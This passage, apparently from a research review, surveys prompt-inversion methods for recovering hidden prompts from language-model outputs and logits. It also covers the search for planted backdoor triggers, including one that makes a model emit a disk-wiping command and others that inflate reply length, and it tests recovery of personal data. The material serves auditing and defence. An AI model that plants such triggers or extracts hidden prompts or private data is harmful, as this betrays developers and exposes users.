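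Tests of large models that guess without searching can help separate the two explanations. The small inverter does better on prompts similar to its training data. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model two examples of outputs with their prompts, and it recovered 4% of prompts exactly, compared with 21.1% for output2prompt. Morris and colleagues also found that their inverter clearly beat guesses from examples, even GPT-4's.

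A large model prompted with a few examples can recover unfamiliar prompts more accurately than a trained inverter. Ye and colleagues tested inverters on prompts from Anthropic HH, a collection of conversations unlike the inverters' training data. Given outputs from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4o with four examples reached a BLEU of 29.6 without testing any candidate prompts, while output2prompt reached 12.4.

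Role-playing instructions and maths problems may be just as unfamiliar to output2prompt, so some of Reverse Prompt Engineering's lead probably comes from GPT-3.5's general knowledge. Li and Klabjan's comparison of their four versions shows that testing and revising guesses also help. A fairer test would give both methods a model of the same size. Inv2A comes closer because a 7-billion-parameter model writes its guesses. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model writing the guesses instead, its BLEU on the Anthropic HH prompts was 30.4, slightly above GPT-4o's.

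The same tests suggest that search would benefit from a newer proposer. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5, guesses based on examples improved from an average BLEU of 15.5 to 26.8 across eight collections of more familiar prompts.

### Random prompts and natural ones

With full logits, SODA recovered 79.5% of the random prompts exactly, while a trained inverter recovered 3.9%. From text alone, SODA recovered 3.6% and the inverter 0.5%. Skapars and colleagues had trained the inverter, a 60-million-parameter model, on random prompts of the same lengths.

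A trained inverter's main strength is its knowledge of what people tend to write, which doesn't help it recover random prompts. If an output mentions bees and honey, the inverter can make a good guess at the question even when half of the question's words are missing from the output. In a random prompt, the other tokens don't help it guess the missing ones. SODA doesn't depend on this knowledge, and it also has the target model's weights.

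Skapars and colleagues trained more inverters on natural text and tested them with 25 output tokens and no logits. The table shows the percentage of prompts recovered exactly.

| Training prompts | Tested on random tokens | Tested on Reddit comments | Tested on children's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Reddit comments | 0.3 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| Children's stories | 0.2 | 9.9 | 29.4 |

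An inverter trained on stories recovered 29.4% of story prompts from text alone. The paper doesn't report SODA's recovery rate on stories without logits, but to match the inverter, that rate would have to be eight times SODA's text-only rate on random prompts. With full logits, SODA's recovery rate was only about a fifth higher on stories (95.7%) than on random prompts, so the inverter would probably recover more story prompts from text alone.

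The choice of one output token also helps SODA. In Skapars and colleagues' tests on prompts of up to three tokens, extending the output from one token to 100 lowered SODA's recovery from 99.9% to 94.1%, even when it had all the logits. PILS does much better with longer outputs. On held-out prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 24.3% exactly from one output token and 51.1% from 64. Nazir and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model often repeats or paraphrases parts of the prompt only later in its reply.

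One version of PILS, trained on 16 output tokens, recovered 23.4% of a set of coding prompts when given 16 tokens and 56.7% when given 32. The coding prompts weren't in its training data. But on the Anthropic HH prompts, the best version recovered only 13%.

No published test appears to compare PILS and SODA on the same prompts. Many of the prompts that PILS recovers are longer than those SODA regularly finds. Nazir and colleagues' examples include *How has the rise of streaming services impacted the music industry?* SODA recovered none of 5,000 realistic prompts of 15 to 24 tokens. Skapars and colleagues' inverter also recovered none of these, but they had trained it only on random tokens.

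### How to read a cosine similarity

Several of these comparisons rely on cosine similarity. In the test on random prompts, the Prompt Inversion Attack placed 0.0% of tokens correctly from text alone, yet its guesses had a cosine similarity of 61.5 to the originals. That score is a reasonable estimate of the floor for this test. A similarity c can then be rescaled as

(c − 61.5) / (100 − 61.5)

so that the floor becomes zero and a perfect match becomes 100%.

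| Method and what it had to work from | Tokens in the right place (%) | Cosine similarity | Rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA, logits | 83.8 | 94.3 | 85 |
| Prompt Inversion Attack, logits | 30.6 | 73.3 | 31 |
| GCG, logits | 29.1 | 72.6 | 29 |
| PEZ, logits | 17.7 | 68.1 | 17 |
| Trained inverter, logits | 4.0 | 63.1 | 4 |
| Prompt Inversion Attack, text | 0.0 | 61.5 | 0 |

The rescaled scores almost equal the share of correct tokens. An inverter with a similarity of 63.1, which seems respectable, had recovered almost nothing. The two measures wouldn't agree this closely for natural text, where a paraphrase can have a high similarity while sharing few tokens with the original.

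When accuracy is close to zero, even the ranking of methods is unreliable. On the 5,000 realistic prompts, the Prompt Inversion Attack had the highest similarity of any method, 64.5, but 0.0% of its tokens were in the right place. SODA had a lower similarity, 60.2, but placed 2.6% of tokens correctly.

The floor also differs between embedding models, which may be why Li and Klabjan's lead on system prompts varied so much between them. Similarity can also be high when BLEU is low, as in Zhang and colleagues' ShareGPT results, where similarity was 84.2 and BLEU was 2.5. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting cosine similarity because it tends to be very high for every method.

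### Combining search with an inverter

Inv2A has an optional search step for cases where the target output is too improbable under the recovered prompt. The target model writes three paraphrases of the output. Inv2A then recovers a prompt from each paraphrase and keeps the prompt under which the original output is most probable.

In Ye and colleagues' test, this raised exact recovery slightly, from 6.65% to 7.05%, and BLEU from 35.2 to 36.0. A second round of rewriting added 0.1 to BLEU and did not change exact recovery. The search step took less than a second on average, and only about 15% of prompts needed it.

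The genetic algorithm made an inverter's guesses less similar to the original prompts, whereas this search made them slightly more similar. A likely reason is that every candidate in this search comes from the inverter, so the search can't end up with garbled text that happens to score well. This also means it can't find a prompt that the inverter would never generate.

A simpler combination would be to draw many guesses from an inverter, run each through the target model and keep the one whose reply best fits the observed output. This might have worked in one example from *PTP*, where the hidden prompt was *How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?* and one of seven sampled guesses matched it exactly. Checking all seven would take seven queries, compared with about 30 tests in Reverse Prompt Engineering. *PTP* leaves out such refinement to keep inversion to a single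 pass, so it is unknown how often this method would pick the right guess.

### Choosing a method

| What the searcher has | Goal | Number of prompts | Best-supported choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few text outputs | Similar outputs | Up to a few thousand | Reverse Prompt Engineering |
| Text outputs and a supply of similar prompts | Close wording | Thousands | output2prompt or PTP |
| Log probabilities for many output tokens | Exact wording | Hundreds or more | PILS |
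| Weights and the full logits of one output token | Exact wording of a very short prompt | A few | SODA |
| Weights and text outputs | Close wording | Thousands | Inv2A |

The numbers of prompts are approximate, and an already trained inverter can be worth trying on a single prompt. Search or a large general-purpose model becomes a stronger option when the prompts are unfamiliar.

TriviaLLM's developer has the weights and one sentence of text, and wants the exact wording of a single prompt. SODA rarely succeeds without logits, so the developer might do better to train an inverter, even for one prompt. The app's past quiz questions would be suitable training prompts, and the developer can generate the outputs without paying for queries. The developer can also run any question the inverter suggests through the model to check whether it produces the insult.

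## What search has recovered in applied tests

Most experiments on prompt search measure how many test prompts a method recovers. Researchers have also tried prompt search on practical tasks: finding secret phrases planted in a model, investigating disputed outputs, extracting private data, and recovering the prompt behind an admired text to reuse it.

### Planted triggers

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can train the model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. Security researchers call the phrase a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor or trojan. An auditor who recovers the trigger can study the backdoor and retrain the model to remove it.

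The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested whether search could find triggers from text alone. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, ten for each of 100 target texts (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). Competitors had the weights, all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

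Making the model produce the target texts was easy. The winning team used GCG and scored 0.987 out of 1 for this. But its strings scored 0.167 for resembling the planted triggers, about the same as sentences drawn at random from text like the known triggers, which score between 0.14 and 0.17. On the practice models, searches easily found strings that were better than the planted triggers at producing the target texts, so improving that score led the searches away from the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between the two measures widens in larger models, but does not test this.

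Skapars and colleagues later ran SODA, their gradient search over token mixtures, on the practice version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with access to the model's output logits. SODA recovered six triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 steps. Four were lists of unrelated words, such as *older filter then brands external*, which makes the model write a command that overwrites a disk with random data. The other two were strings of random letters and digits.

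The logits probably explain much of the improvement. Many strings can make the model produce the same text, but only the planted trigger is expected to reproduce its logits exactly. Skapars and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and don't report how many triggers they searched for, so the six recoveries don't give a success rate.

To use SODA, an auditor also needs the model's weights, the trigger's length (or a separate run for each possible length) and the logits the model produced when someone ran it on the trigger. Those logits were easy to get in a test with published triggers, but a real auditor would need a record of the backdoor in use. An auditor who only suspects a backdoor has no target output to search from.

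Skapars and colleagues predict that search will recover rare triggers better than a trained inverter, though they didn't test an inverter on the triggers. Attackers choose strings that ordinary users won't type by accident, so the patterns an inverter learns from ordinary prompts are little help. SODA starts with equal weight on every token, so its starting point doesn't favor common phrases over odd strings.

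### Searching without a recorded output

Two methods from 2026 look for triggers without a recorded output. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model write too much, which costs customers money because many services charge by the token. They trained models to summarize text and planted triggers such as *Tell me seriously*. On legal cases, this phrase made summaries about seven times as long as requested.

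Their search uses no gradients:

1. Add each English token in the vocabulary to a request for a short summary and measure how much longer the replies become.
2. Keep the ten best tokens.
3. Extend each of them by one more token, try every order, and again keep the ten best candidates.
4. Repeat until an extra token improves the score by less than 10%.

Reply length alone is a poor search objective because the top candidates are words like *extensively* and *detailed*, which lengthen any model's replies. Li and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when a candidate changes the model's hidden state in the same direction as openly asking for a long summary. In one poisoned model, the penalty moved *seriously* from 150th to seventh place among single tokens. *CSO-LLM* (2026) had already used this type of penalty to find triggers in text classifiers.

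For *Tell me seriously*, the search with the penalty recovered 24 to 30 of 30 trigger tokens, depending on the model and the type of text, compared with 7 to 19 without it. The totals appear to count three tokens in each of ten poisoned models. The penalty also reduced false alarms from 66 of 80 clean models to 13.

The recovered triggers were accurate enough to repair the models. Li and colleagues trained each poisoned model to give replies of normal length when its recovered trigger was present. The real trigger then lengthened replies by at most 13.5% on average.

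This search works without an example of the backdoor in use, but the auditor has to guess that the backdoor affects length and know where in the prompt to put the candidates. The auditor also needs 150 clean examples each of short and long summaries. On one A100, a data-centre GPU, testing every token individually takes 7 to 20 minutes. Finding a three-token trigger takes about 51 times as long as that test, and choosing the settings takes another 210 times as long as the same test. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the total is 65 to 87 hours.

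Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get candidate triggers from the poisoned model itself. They give it only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue under 510 sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their training examples, including the trigger. The method collects phrases that recur in the outputs and tests them on ordinary questions. It favours phrases that make the model's output more predictable and unlike its normal answers, and that have little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt.

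This method detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code, though one of these triggers didn't resemble the planted one.

Finding a working trigger is easier than finding the exact one because parts of a trigger often work. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A partial trigger is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but it may not reveal what the attacker wrote.

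Bullwinkel and colleagues search for candidates without assuming anything about the hidden behaviour, but their final check depends on what that behaviour is. When the behaviour is a fixed output, the check measures how similar the model's replies are to one another. When it involves code, the check counts security flaws. Other behaviours would need other measures.

The method also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test used one sampling setting and texts of about 30 tokens, so a wider sweep might have found more.

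Search can also help check training data for hidden influences. Hu and colleagues used SALVE to find the animal preference behind sets of number sequences. SALVE could identify the animal even when ordinary training on the numbers didn't give another model the preference. Someone checking a dataset could therefore find a hidden instruction that a trial training run would not reveal. But the main test used the weights of the model that generated the sequences.

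### Disputed outputs

A customer says TriviaLLM wrote an insult, and its developer wants to know whether the model could have written it. Skapars and colleagues propose running SODA on the disputed output. If SODA finds a prompt that reproduces the logits exactly, the model almost certainly produced the output from that prompt, since SODA has returned no false matches on full logits.

A failed search is harder to interpret. SODA finds about 90% of four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, so when it fails, Skapars and colleagues conclude with 90% confidence that the prompt has some other length. But the right confidence also depends on how likely a four-token prompt was before the search.

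Let h be the probability, before the search, that the prompt has four tokens, and m the share of four-token prompts that the search misses. If the prompt has another length, a search for four tokens should always fail. Bayes' rule then gives

P(four tokens | failure) = hm / (hm + 1 − h)

Suppose 800 of 1,000 disputed outputs came from four-token prompts. The search misses 10% of these, or 80, and fails on all 200 of the others. Four-token prompts therefore account for 80 of the 280 failures, or 29%. If only 100 of the 1,000 outputs came from four-token prompts, they would account for 10 of the 910 failures, or about 1%. The reported confidence implies 10%, which is correct only if four-token prompts produced 10/19, or about 53%, of the outputs.

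The same formula applies to the developer's wider question. Here h is the chance that the model produced the output at all, and m is the share of all plausible prompts that the search misses. Suppose h is 50% and the prompt is equally likely to be any length from one to ten tokens. With full logits and 100,000 steps at each length, SODA misses 20.5% of random prompts on TinyStories-33M, so a failed search lowers the chance that the model produced the output to 17%. On Qwen-2.5-3B it misses 57%, so the chance falls only to 36%. SODA recovered no realistic prompts of 15 to 24 tokens, so if the prompt was one of those, a failed search leaves the chance at 50%.

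Skapars and colleagues didn't simulate a dispute over whether a model produced an output, and such a dispute is hard to imagine because the method needs logits. If the logits come from the developer's own records, those records already show that the model produced the output. The method would be more useful if the accuser supplied the logits, for example in a screenshot of token probabilities, and the developer suspected a forgery. Most accusers would have only text, and SODA recovers so few prompts from text that a failed search is little evidence that the model didn't produce it.

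### Private data

People often put personal information in their prompts, so someone who obtains a model's output might try to recover that information. Skapars and colleagues tested this kind of recovery on TinyStories-33M, using 5,000 synthetic prompts of 15 to 24 tokens that contained invented names, passwords, addresses and identity numbers.

SODA recovered no prompt in full, but it put 139 of about 20,300 personal tokens (0.7%) in the right place. PEZ put 54 in the right place, GCG 29, and the trained inverter 4.

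| Type of token | Number in the prompts | Recovered by SODA | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given names | 2,935 | 29 | 1.0 |
| Surnames | 1,613 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Identity card numbers | 1,374 | 15 | 1.1 |
| Passwords | 1,040 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Credit card numbers | 611 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Social security numbers | 1,237 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Not personal | 77,228 | 2,260 | 2.9 |

These figures count tokens rather than complete items. Nine password tokens may come from nine different passwords, and a fragment of a password is of little use to a thief. Personal tokens were about a quarter as likely to be recovered as other tokens, probably because names and numbers are harder to infer from context.

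Skapars and colleagues conclude that only an attacker with a large collection of outputs could threaten users' privacy. Even that attacker would have trouble using the results, because SODA guessed correctly at only about one position in 40 and nothing marks the correct guesses. The researchers could count them because they had the original prompts.

Using TinyStories-33M may have made recovery harder, because SODA does better on text that resembles the training data and this model learned from children's stories, which contain few passwords. But it may also have made recovery easier, because SODA recovers prompts of more than a few tokens more often from this model than from the larger ones.

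### Reusing prompts

Someone who wants a text like one they admire can use any prompt that works well, even if it isn't the original. Li and Klabjan tested Reverse Prompt Engineering, their search method in which a language model proposes candidate prompts, for this purpose. They ran it on a marketing plan for an energy drink, the design of the video game *Don't Starve*, and the lyrics of Taylor Swift's "Cruel Summer" and Metallica's "Master of Puppets". For each text, the search proposed a prompt that might have produced it. They then changed the prompt's subject, for example from an energy drink to a smartphone for people over 65, and generated a new text.

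College students compared each new text with one generated from a standard template for the same task, without knowing which was which. Seven students judged each pair.

| Type of text | Pairs | Judgements for the recovered prompt | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing plans | 3 | 19 of 21 | 90.5 |
| Game designs | 3 | 16 of 21 | 76.2 |
| Song lyrics | 6 | 31 of 42 | 73.8 |

The recovered prompts won all 12 pairs, three of them by only four votes to three. All the pairs came from four starting texts, so the sample is effectively smaller than 84 judgements.

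The study measures how useful the prompts are, not how accurately the search recovers hidden ones. The two songs and the game weren't generated by prompting a language model, so the search had no original prompt to find. The students never saw the prompts. They judged new texts on other subjects, and a prompt can produce a good smartphone plan without resembling any prompt that someone wrote.

The comparison also doesn't show that the search caused the improvement over the template. A prompt based on a particular marketing plan can specify the sections and details in that plan, while a general template may not. GPT-3.5's first guess at a prompt, before any testing or revision, might have beaten the template too, but Li and Klabjan didn't include it in the comparison.
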